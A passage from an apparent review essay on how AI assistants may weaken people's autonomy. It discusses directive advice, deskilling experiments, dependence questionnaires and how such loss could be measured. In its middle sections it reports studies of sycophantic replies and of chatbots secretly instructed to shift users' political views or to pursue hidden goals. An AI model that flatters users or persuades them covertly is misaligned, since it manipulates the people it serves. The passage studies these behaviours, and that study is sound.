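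Users rated whole conversations, and we don't know how they would have rated less directive ones. They may also have liked the clear answers for being useful. But a company that trained an assistant on these ratings would risk making it decide for people more often, much as OpenAI's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have made GPT-4o more flattering.

Anthropic's own training may not encourage disempowering replies. Sharma and colleagues had a model write 3,600 conversations that could invite such replies, for example because the user asks what to do, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. They generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Then they used a preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to choose the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets. If the preference model favoured disempowering replies,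 it would choose them more often as the sets grew. The rate hardly changed, so this preference model neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged them.

The model that judged the replies was unreliable. It sometimes classified identical advice differently because one version added something like "but you know best", and Sharma and colleagues warn that the true effect may be smaller than they measured. Other preference models may be less neutral, such as the public one that gave the least directive models the lowest scores in tests by Cheng, Lam and colleagues.

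Developers can also train against related habits such as sycophancy. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, which Willison (2026) quotes, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic then used guidance examples in training and found that Claude Opus 4.7 showed half as much sycophancy in relationship guidance as Opus 4.6. However, a less sycophantic assistant can still make all the decisions for someone who asks it to.

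### Whether advice changes what people believe, value and do

Experiments can establish causes that transcripts can't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which 1,372 people could consult an AI assistant while answering questions from a reasoning test. Accurate advice raised their scores, and faulty advice lowered them below the scores of people without an assistant. Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it led them to wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt an answer with little scrutiny and let it override their own judgement. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a similar effect, even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. These results show how readily people defer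 in the moment, but not whether they keep deferring.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot's influence on moral judgements lasts. On a nine-point scale, 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings, and had neutral conversations about four others. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. People found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, so they may not have noticed its influence.

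The design makes these changes hard to interpret. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way on a second rating. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled this out, but the ratings for the neutral conversations already averaged about 5.5, so their stability is weak evidence. People also discussed the morality of an act only with the persuasive chatbot, and thinking an act over might change someone's rating regardless of what the chatbot argues. The effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts was inconsistent.

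The evidence about actions comes from a much larger trial, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In it, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who discussed personal matters said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. People were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as trivial advice, and more than 60% of them did. Giving GPT-4o personal details about participants slightly raised the share who said they followed its advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

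People who followed the advice may have thought it over and agreed, rather than simply deferred to it. The trial also relied on participants' own reports and didn't compare GPT-4o with a human adviser. But careful people would probably be choosier about advice when more is at stake, and the participants don't seem to have been. At the follow-up, those who had discussed a personal problem also had no better well-being than those who had talked about hobbies.

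People may become more willing to take an AI model's advice as they receive more of it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the model had no information about them, another had their conversations from previous days, and a third had a summary of a questionnaire they had filled in. With all three versions, people's willingness to take the advice rose by a little under a tenth of a standard deviation per session.

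People who used the version that had no information about them, or the version with a memory, also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. This matters for autonomy if other people help us think for ourselves. People whose version had the questionnaire summary showed no such decline. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model using a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend, but they didn't test this. People's general confidence in their own abilities didn't differ between the versions, but since everyone in the study used an AI model, we can't tell whether five days of advice affected it.

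### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company might try to change people's opinions without their asking for advice. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters and a chatbot the researchers had built to resemble commercial ones. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used an ordinary version throughout, and some of these had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

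Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation shifted it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would have moved the vote by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have moved it by 21 points.

The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. Rarity doesn't fully explain the weak result, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who saw the chatbot's arguments, perhaps because a passing remark is less persuasive than a full discussion. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were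 less inclined to keep using it, so a company that tried this could lose customers.

The comparison favours the open conversation somewhat, because the researchers measured its effect straight afterwards. In a side experiment, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot, which presented it favourably to some of them. Those people's views moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. Some of the 21 points would probably have faded too. Velez and colleagues also studied only one political issue and deliberately kept the chatbot restrained. A more determined company might achieve more, at a greater risk of discovery.

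These results are reassuring about hidden political influence but less so about the nurse, who asks her assistant directly and at length. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures in which about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude were requests for a voting recommendation. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, people asked what to do in their own lives in about 6% of conversations.

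## Losing the skill and persistence to act alone

The nurse who asks an assistant to settle each quarrel with her boyfriend gets less practice at settling them herself. If she gets worse at it as a result, she has more reason to ask next time, even if she isn't attached to the assistant.

### How help could weaken a skill

The argument is that help removes practice, which weakens people's skill and confidence, and that weaker skill makes further help more attractive. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, explains that people often learn more durably when they have to recall things for themselves and correct their own mistakes, although this makes practice feel harder. An assistant that does the hard part for them may therefore prevent much of the learning.

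*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that help also changes how long people expect a task to take. If the nurse can get a reply to her sister in a minute, spending half an hour working one out alone starts to feel like a waste. She also stops finding out what she can do without help, so she has less reason to trust herself.

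Relying on AI doesn't always make people less confident in their own abilities. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, cite research in which doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses after relying on AI. But in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people had AI help with a game and then played without it. They rated their success in the unaided round more highly than people who had never had help, though they hadn't reliably played better. People who overrate themselves like this may ask for less help, but they also see no need to practise.

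### Taking the assistant away

Liu and colleagues tested the first part of this argument in three short experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it the solutions, so people could simply type "answer?". The instructions had said that the assistant would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones. After the 12th problem, the researchers removed it without further warning, and everyone did the same last three problems alone.

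Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on correct answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up. The table gives the results for the last three problems in each experiment.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: after AI help | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: after AI help | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
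| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (difference not significant) |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a serious flaw. To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with GPT-5 could pass that test by copying its answers. The test and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. The AI group therefore probably kept more people who were bad at fractions, which would have lowered its score on the last three problems.

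In the second experiment, 667 people first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers dropped those who solved none. This time they excluded similar shares of the two groups, about 12% and 13%. They also gave the group without AI a sidebar of worked examples and later removed it, so that both groups lost something from the screen. The gap in solving shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but remained statistically significant, including among people who had solved all three easy problems. The gap in skipping shrank to about 3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

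The third experiment used practice reading questions for the SAT, an American college entrance test. People answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three more alone. The group that had used GPT-5 solved fewer and skipped more, and both differences were significant. The researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts that fast.

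These results are stronger evidence of worse performance than of lost persistence. The difference in skipping was significant in only two of the experiments, including the flawed one. Skipping is also a doubtful measure of persistence when nothing depends on the answer. Someone who has just watched GPT-5 do fractions instantly may decide that doing them by hand for a flat fee is silly, and still persist at things she cares about.

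The people without AI had also just practised on the earlier problems, so those who had AI may have missed useful practice rather than lost a skill they already had. Liu and colleagues tested everyone within minutes, so we don't know whether the effect lasts until the next day.

GPT-5 didn't need to flatter people or prolong the conversation to produce this effect. It only gave them correct answers on request.

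### Answers and hints

Liu and colleagues asked people in the second experiment how they had used GPT-5. Most (61%) said they mainly got answers from it, 27% asked for hints or clarification, and 12% didn't use it. On the last three problems, those who mainly got answers solved 65% and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, close to the results of the group without AI.

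People chose how to use GPT-5, and those who wanted to finish quickly probably asked for answers, so the results don't establish that answers are harmful or that hints are harmless. The groups scored similarly on the three easy problems, but such a short test can't show who was bored.

The people who ignored GPT-5 show how much this kind of self-selection can matter. They solved 89% of the last problems, compared with 77% for the group that never had access, though both had practised without AI. They can't have learned from an assistant they didn't use, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are "not necessarily causal".

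Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested whether hints are better than solutions in a trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. They assigned some to practise with ordinary GPT-4, others with a version that had safeguards and gave hints instead of solutions, and the rest without AI. Fan reports that, compared with the group without AI, students with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better in practice but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. Those with the safeguarded version did 127% better in practice and had no detectable deficit in the exam.

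This is much stronger evidence that an assistant's design matters. But even the safeguarded version, which more than doubled students' practice scores, didn't clearly improve their exam results. So how well people do with an assistant is a poor guide to what they can do without it.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) identifies six experiments, including its own, that randomly steered learners towards different ways of using the same AI tool. In four, learners steered towards doing more of the work themselves scored higher on later tests. The other two found no such benefit.

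### When AI access improves learning

In their own experiment, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students in half of the rooms could use AI. They scored about 7 percentage points higher than the others on a test they then took unaided, and about 4 points higher a week later, though the later difference fell just short of statistical significance. Cheating may explain some of the immediate gain, since more of the students with AI broke the rules of the first test, but nobody did so a week later.

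Most of those who used AI had it explain concepts. About 9% only had it write for them, and their advantage had disappeared by the second session. This comparison is weak because the second group probably had fewer than ten people, and they had chosen to use AI that way.

Contractor and Reyes explain the overall result as a balance between two effects. Students can learn more from each minute of reading because they can ask the AI questions. But if the AI writes the essay, they have less reason to make an effort, and so learn less. The gain evidently outweighed the loss in their experiment. They also pooled 14 other studies and found an average benefit to learning of 0.19 standard deviations, which is evidence against the claim that AI generally makes people less capable.

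Time may be part of the explanation. Students with and without AI spent about equally long on the task in this experiment, so those with AI could use any time they saved on writing to read. At home, a student who finishes sooner can stop instead of reading more.

### Months and years of use

The largest long-term study fits this explanation. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students for 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18%, but their monthly closed-book exam scores fell by 20% within six months. High school and college entrance exam scores fell by 18% and 24% respectively, and the full loss took about two years to emerge. According to The Decoder, the time students spent on homework fell from 64 to 45 minutes.

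About 80% of the AI users finished their homework exceptionally fast and got high marks for it, which suggests that they had AI do it. The losses were concentrated among these students. Students who used AI but spent as long on homework as non-users lost little.

Strömberg and colleagues compared how scores changed among students who took up AI at different times, without assigning anyone to use it, and relied on students' own reports of when they started. If some students turned to AI because they were losing interest in school, their exam scores might have fallen anyway. Students who kept spending as long on their homework were probably also more diligent. The study is still a reason to take the short experiments seriously, since a loss that takes two years to appear would not show up in a week-long trial.

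A 12-week trial avoided self-selection by randomly choosing which students could ask an AI system for extra help. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani recruited more than 200 students from chess clubs and gave all of them automatic tips at key moments, but only some could also ask for help whenever they liked. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who could ask for help improved by 30%, compared with 64% for those who couldn't. Both groups improved, so the gap could open without anyone losing skill. But having more control over the help they received left students less able to play well by themselves, which counts against the view that more choice always makes people more autonomous.

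### Doctors who use AI routinely

Most of these people were learning something new, whereas the nurse has been making her own decisions for years. The best-known evidence that people can lose a skill they already have comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors in Poland before and after their clinics introduced AI that points out possible growths. Every doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards.

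*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published criticisms. The before and after groups of patients differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find, and the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though one might expect them to if the doctors had lost skill. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats the result as an early signal that needs testing, which seems right.

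Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. Inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, that final rate did not differ significantly from the starting rate.

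The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some of their colonoscopies when researchers measured their performance without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once people stop using AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may have hardly relied on AI, since it didn't help them find more polyps. Several of the inexperienced doctors also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest loss.

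The evidence that adults lose an established skill is therefore thin and mixed. The evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning, but it mostly shows them failing to gain a skill rather than losing one.

### When a lost skill is lost autonomy

Nobody keeps every skill, and most people don't mind. Buijsman and colleagues deal with this by treating autonomy as specific to a domain, an area of skill or expertise such as coding or medical diagnosis. People have autonomy in a domain if they can make informed judgements there and form values about it that are really their own.

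Some losses of autonomy in a single domain are worth accepting. For example, a programmer who relies on an AI assistant gradually becomes less able to write code alone. If she can produce better programs with the assistant than she ever could without it, the loss may not be a problem, because she has given up some autonomy in one task to gain more in pursuing her larger goals.

Satellite navigation is a more familiar case. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people who had relied on it more had poorer spatial memory when they had to find their way unaided, with some evidence that the reliance came before the decline. A driver who can't get home without his phone has probably lost some of this skill, but he may also drive to towns he would never have tried to reach with a paper map. He is better off overall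 unless he loses his signal or enjoys finding his own way.

Buijsman and colleagues think it is much worse to lose control over one's decisions and values than to lose the ability to code or do mental arithmetic. They accept the programmer's loss because she uses the assistant to pursue a goal she chose, and she can tell roughly whether it is working. If the nurse lets an assistant decide whether she should leave nursing, she hands over the choice of a goal. She could reply that this leaves her more time for her garden, which she cares about more than her career. That would be a good reason as long as she doesn't also rely on the assistant to decide whether to keep the garden.

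She also needs to notice when the assistant is wrong. Buijsman and colleagues note that AI systems rarely give clear signs that they are failing, so users must rely on their own doubts. Someone who has taken bad advice about a marriage may not find out for years, far longer than it takes a driver to discover that he is in the wrong town. If she has also lost the ability to judge the advice, she can't tell whether relying on the assistant serves her goals.

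### Whether some skills are needed everywhere

Margondai and colleagues argue that AI differs from earlier technologies that raised similar fears because it can take over judgement itself. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and later generations worried about printing, calculators and search engines. A sceptic can point to this history, and Margondai and colleagues accept that none of these technologies caused the feared collapse. But writing replaced some memorising and calculators some arithmetic, while people still had to decide what to do with the results. Margondai and colleagues add that companies design AI systems to increase use, and that a system that remembers its users can adapt to them as they do less for themselves.

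The point about judgement is the most convincing. The ability to weigh reasons helps people choose a job, a partner or a political party. So does the ability to tolerate difficulty, since such choices usually involve some confusion and discomfort. On Meyers's account, these skills are part of autonomy itself. If an assistant weakened them, the nurse couldn't make up for the loss by doing better elsewhere, because she would need the same skills there too.

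But this assumes people have a general skill of weighing reasons and a general tolerance for difficulty, and they may not. A man can spend hours patiently fixing an engine and give up on a conversation with his son after two minutes. If persistence is a collection of separate habits, someone who lets AI do her fractions may become less persistent only with fractions.

Liu and colleagues' experiments can't show whether using an assistant for one kind of task makes people give up sooner on other kinds, because they tested people on the same kind of problem that GPT-5 had just helped with. A better test would follow the assisted task with something quite different, such as planning how to resolve a quarrel.

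*How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) is slightly more relevant to autonomy because it reports effects on how well physics students regulated their own learning. Among the strongest third of students, those who got hints from generative AI scored about half a standard deviation lower on this measure than those who didn't. But this third contained only 41 students, and the effect across all 121 students was only marginally significant. Regulating one's own study of physics is also a narrower ability than directing one's own life.

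Even if these skills are separate, someone could lose many of them by using an assistant for everything. The programmer delegates one kind of work and still gets plenty of practice at deciding things in the rest of her life. The nurse asks about her sister, her boyfriend and her career, so she may have few areas left in which to practise. How much autonomy a user loses probably depends more on how many kinds of decision they hand over than on how often they use the assistant.

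She could probably recover much of what she lost. Margondai and colleagues note that people relearn things much faster than they first learned them. They worry most about work such as flying or medicine, where someone may need a skill before there is time to relearn it. She can usually take a few weeks to decide about leaving nursing, but she can't ask her boyfriend to wait that long for an answer in the middle of an argument.

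A fourteen-year-old who has always asked an assistant how to handle her friends has no earlier skill to recover, and she may not know that she is missing one.

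## How lost autonomy could be measured

Researchers can't simply ask people whether they have become less autonomous. A girl who has never learned to handle her friends without an assistant, for example, can't report a loss she doesn't know about. Bengio and colleagues also note that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for people's dealings with AI, that companies give outsiders little access to real conversations, and that few studies have followed users for long. Without long studies, it is hard to tell whether a change in someone's behaviour is lasting or a brief adjustment to a new tool.

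Researchers can measure particular abilities and habits without agreeing on a definition of autonomy, just as doctors measure blood pressure without agreeing on what health is. But researchers need to say which account of autonomy makes each ability or habit relevant.

### Time, frequency and satisfaction

Companies already record how long and how often people use their products, but these figures are poor measures of autonomy. Someone who sends an assistant's drafts unread may spend less time with it than someone who argues over every line, even though the second person does far more of their own thinking.

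Frequency of use doesn't predict dependence very well. In *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) gave a questionnaire called the LLM-D12 to 386 people in Spain. How often people used AI, together with where they used it, on what device and whether they typed or spoke, explained 18.5% of the variation in their dependence on it for tasks and decisions, and 16.3% of the variation in their dependence on it for company.

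People who used AI several times a day averaged 18.0 on the scale for tasks and decisions, which runs from 6 to 36, while those who used it less than daily averaged 13.5. But scores varied widely within both groups. If they were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen infrequent user would outscore a randomly chosen frequent user about three times in ten.

The link is probably stronger in the general population. To join Tran and colleagues' study, people had to use AI almost daily or feel significantly dependent on it, which would have raised the infrequent users' scores.

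Satisfaction is also a poor measure of lost autonomy, because it can rise along with distress. *Uncovering the nexus between attitudes toward LLMs* describes a group of users who depended more on AI as a companion and found it more helpful in personal matters, but were also more depressed and anxious. Falling satisfaction doesn't prove dependence either, since people can keep wanting something after they stop liking it, in a good marriage as well as in an addiction.

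### Questionnaires

*LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire for measuring dependence on AI. Yankouskaya and colleagues tested 26 statements on 526 people in the UK and kept 12, six about tasks and decisions and six about companionship. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Several earlier questionnaires had borrowed their criteria from addiction, and Yankouskaya and colleagues worried that these criteria would make sensible uses of AI look like an illness. They think dependence doesn't necessarily mean that something has gone wrong, but they also note that dependent people may not see a problem.

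Some of the statements bear directly on autonomy. Someone who agrees with "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions" may have lost some of the self-trust that Benson and McLeod think autonomy requires. Other statements have little to do with autonomy. An accountant who thinks for herself all day could strongly agree that she feels "more rewarded and pleased" when she completes tasks with AI. Two people can therefore have the same total for different reasons, so a researcher interested in autonomy should look at the statements about decisions separately. Among the six statements on tasks and decisions, Tran and colleagues' participants agreed most with the one about feeling rewarded, at 3.1 on average, and least with "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy", at 2.1.

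The questionnaire does well on the usual statistical checks. People who agree with one statement in a set tend to agree with the others, and the two sets measure related but distinct things. But such checks can't show that high scores mean something bad. Satchell, Fido and colleagues' satirical *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)* replaced the references to social media in social media addiction questionnaires with "spending time with friends" and tested the result on 807 people recruited through British universities. The answers were stable over four weeks and correlated with personality and risk-taking in plausible ways. A widely cited scoring rule, which counts even "neither agree nor disagree" towards addiction, would classify 69% of these people as addicted to spending time with friends.

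The LLM-D12 isn't meant to diagnose addiction, so this problem affects it less. But it includes the statement "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone", which most people could say of a friend.

Researchers can also ask people directly about their autonomy. According to Bengio and colleagues, self-determination theory, a school of psychology, stresses a sense of ownership over one's actions. A questionnaire about this sense of ownership would fit Frankfurt's account but share its weakness, because the Deferential Wife would presumably score high. Other people may temporarily overrate their autonomy out of pride, for instance after managing two weeks without AI.

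Self-ratings of particular skills raise similar doubts. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a self-assessment of habits related to critical thinking. The difference may be real, but people who seldom examine their own thinking are poor judges of those habits.

### Classifiers that read conversations

Using models to read conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did to rate disempowerment potential, avoids relying on people's own judgement. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) took a more detailed approach in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, listing 14 behaviours that might indicate emotional overreliance on a companion, such as deferring to its judgement of one's feelings or claiming that only it understands. They listed 35 harms separately so that they could check whether the behaviours and harms occur together instead of assuming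 it.

They applied both lists to 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, leaving out pure roleplay. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63% of the conversations, but in only about 10% of users' messages. Five conversations contained about 60% of the messages with such behaviour. Observable harm appeared in 12 conversations, or 10.5%.

The two most common behaviours Nguyen and colleagues counted were talking about one's private life and treating the AI as a real companion, and they stress that neither is harmful in itself. Emotional deference, which appeared in 13 conversations, is closer to lost autonomy, at least on Meyers's account. One woman told her AI companion that she would hold it responsible if she and her boyfriend broke up and things went badly. She may have handed the decision over, or she may have been reminding the companion and herself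 that its advice had consequences.

The researchers found "autonomy loss", one of the listed harms, in only two conversations. This doesn't show that it is rare, because most of the evidence would lie outside the chat. The categories of behaviour and harm also overlap. Emotional dependence counts as a behaviour and dependency as a harm, so it isn't surprising that they often appeared together.

To validate their categories, the researchers had three to five people read each conversation independently. Agreement was good, with a median of 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers then tested whether three open models could detect the same behaviours. For 12 of the 14, at least one set-up met the researchers' standard. No set-up detected any instance of the other two, feeling no need to talk to other people and returning compulsively. These were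 the rarest in the sample, with six instances between them, but they are among the most relevant to dependence.

The successful detectors would do worse in real use, because a fifth of the messages in each test contained the behaviour. Suppose a detector for emotional deference finds 93% of cases in such a test, and 93% of the messages it flags are true cases. In the full set of conversations, only about 0.7% of users' messages showed emotional deference. There, only roughly 27% of the messages it flags would be true cases, because a much larger share of messages could be flagged by mistake. The true figure might be higher, because the researchers deliberately included difficult messages in their tests. They also warn against expecting the same precision elsewhere.

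Nguyen and colleagues also had little chance to see anyone change, because half of the 63 people whose records included usable dates had donated histories covering no more than a few hours.

### Rejecting bad advice

A person who still judges for herself should sometimes reject what an assistant tells her. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they thought well of AI.

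The overall rate at which people override advice is misleading. Suppose an assistant gives a man 100 pieces of advice, 90 of them good, and he rejects ten. His override rate is 10% whether he rejected the ten bad pieces or ten of the good ones. Researchers therefore need to measure the rejection rates for good and bad advice separately. Someone who judges well rejects most of the bad advice and little of the good.

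This measure fits Meyers's account, because it tests whether people still use their skills when an assistant is there to do the work. It is hard to apply to personal questions, which often have no right answer. Researchers could instead use advice that is bad by the person's own standards. For example, if the nurse has said she won't move away from her mother, they could show her a fictional assistant's recommendation to take a job abroad and see whether she objects. Bengio and colleagues mention that organisations could run "reliance drills" to detect overreliance among their staff. Nobody should plant bad advice in real conversations about someone's marriage, so drills about private life would have to be openly hypothetical.

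### Trying to cut down

*Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026) points out that, unlike clinical tests for addiction, the LLM-D12 doesn't require relapse or a total loss of control. Researchers who want to know whether people can stop therefore have to ask them separately how often they have tried to use AI less and what happened when they did.

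On Frankfurt's account, a failed attempt to stop using an assistant is good evidence of lost autonomy, since the person is like a smoker who hates his own craving. But this indicator misses everyone who has never tried to stop, including the most contented dependent users. Researchers could include them by asking all participants to try limiting their use for a week. They would also have to allow for circumstances, since an office worker may fail to give up AI only because her employer requires it.

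Willingness to pay for limits could reveal the same conflict in people who haven't tried to cut down. Suppose the nurse would want $200 to give up her assistant for a month, but would also pay $5 for a setting that stops her from asking it about her boyfriend after midnight. The $5 suggests that she doesn't trust herself to use the assistant as she would like, whereas the $200 shows only that she values it. Such offers should involve real money, because people may claim to want limits they wouldn't buy. Even then, rich people would pay more than poor people for the same limit, and some people would buy it just because they like to keep things orderly.

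### Whom people consult

On causal relational accounts of autonomy, it matters whether people still talk things over with others. Akbulut and colleagues found that five days of talking to an AI model made some people less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice. A researcher could ask the nurse to name the people she consulted about her last three important decisions.

The number of people a woman consults about her relationship would be a poor measure on its own. Four friends who all dislike her boyfriend may help her think less than one friend who takes his side for ten minutes. It would be better to also ask whether anyone disagreed with her and what she made of it.

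### Approval after an informed review

Researchers could test for reflective endorsement, as Friedman and Christman understand it. They would show the nurse a summary of what she has asked over the year, explain how the company tuned the assistant, and ask whether she approves of her habit. Drawing on the interviews in *Conceptualising Reflective Use* (2026), they could also ask, for example, whether it made sense to use AI for a given purpose and how it may have influenced her judgement.

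Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) ran something close to such a review in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* For a month, 22 adults talked to a chatbot called Day, which had a hidden goal for each conversation. The researchers then showed them its instructions and the profile it had built of them. Some people felt empowered, while others were disenchanted. Yun and colleagues were studying who seemed to control the conversation, and explicitly set autonomy aside, so we can't tell how many of these people would have approved of a long-standing habit. But the split reactions suggest that people would answer differently if asked for their approval without this information.

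The way researchers conduct the review may also change the result. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial by Soh and colleagues in which people reflected on their careers, either by talking to a GPT-4o agent or by writing answers to fixed questions. Those who talked to the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. The agent may have helped them notice real doubts, or it may have created new ones. Either way, an assistant shouldn't run a review of whether someone relies too much on assistants.

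Benson's fashion-conscious student shows that endorsement can't be the only test. Disapproval is more informative. If the nurse is dismayed when she sees what she has handed over, that counts as a loss by her own standards, though a reviewer could dismay almost anyone by presenting it in a frightening enough way.

### The independence gap

The most direct indicator is what people can do after the AI is gone. The independence gap can be defined like this:

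independence gap = unaided performance without prior AI use − unaided performance after AI use

A positive gap means people who have used AI do worse on their own than people who haven't. The table shows the gap in solve rates for the three experiments by Liu and colleagues.

| Experiment | Never had AI | After AI help | Gap in percentage points | Gap as a share of the score without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
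| Fractions, with the flawed exclusions | 74% | 57% | 17 | 23% |
| Fractions, improved design | 77% | 71% | 6 | 8% |
| Reading | 89% | 76% | 13 | 15% |

The gap can also be negative. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had used AI to learn a topic scored about 7 points higher on an unaided test, so their gap was about −7.

It helps to report a drop in performance both in percentage points and as a share of the original rate. Bengio and colleagues report that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by 6% after months of using it. This appears to be the Polish colonoscopy study, in which case the fall was 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate.

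A gap can open because AI users get worse or because the other group improves with practice. In the second fractions experiment, everyone first tried three problems without AI, so we can compare people's last scores with their first. The group that never had AI gained 1 point. People who mainly got answers from GPT-5 lost 11 points, those who asked it for hints or clarification gained 5, and those who ignored it gained 11. Weighting these three groups by size gives an average loss of about 4 points for people with access to GPT-5, so most of the gap came from their decline.

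That would be evidence of lost skill if the first and last problems were equally hard. If the last ones were harder, the group without AI may have kept up only because it had practised, and those who had used AI could have fallen behind without losing any skill.

The independence gap fits Meyers's account only if the skill being measured is part of autonomy, which skill with fractions isn't. To measure a gap in self-direction, researchers would need a task such as an unfamiliar dilemma. They might tell the nurse that a friend has offered her a share in a café, and give her half an hour alone to decide what she would do and why. The next day, an interviewer would change one detail that ought to matter to her, given her reasons, and one that ought not to. Assessors who didn't know whether she had used AI would then score how well her decision fitted what she said she cared about. They wouldn't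 score whether she took the share, since an autonomous person could reasonably accept or decline it.

If the gap closes after a month without AI, she was probably out of practice, but if it remains, that is much stronger evidence of a lasting loss.

### Tests of models

It is far quicker to test a model than to follow its users for a year. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 models on six behaviours that they think support people's agency:

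- asking clarifying questions
- not steering people away from their own values
- correcting misinformation
- leaving important decisions to the user
- encouraging learning
- declining to become someone's partner or professional adviser

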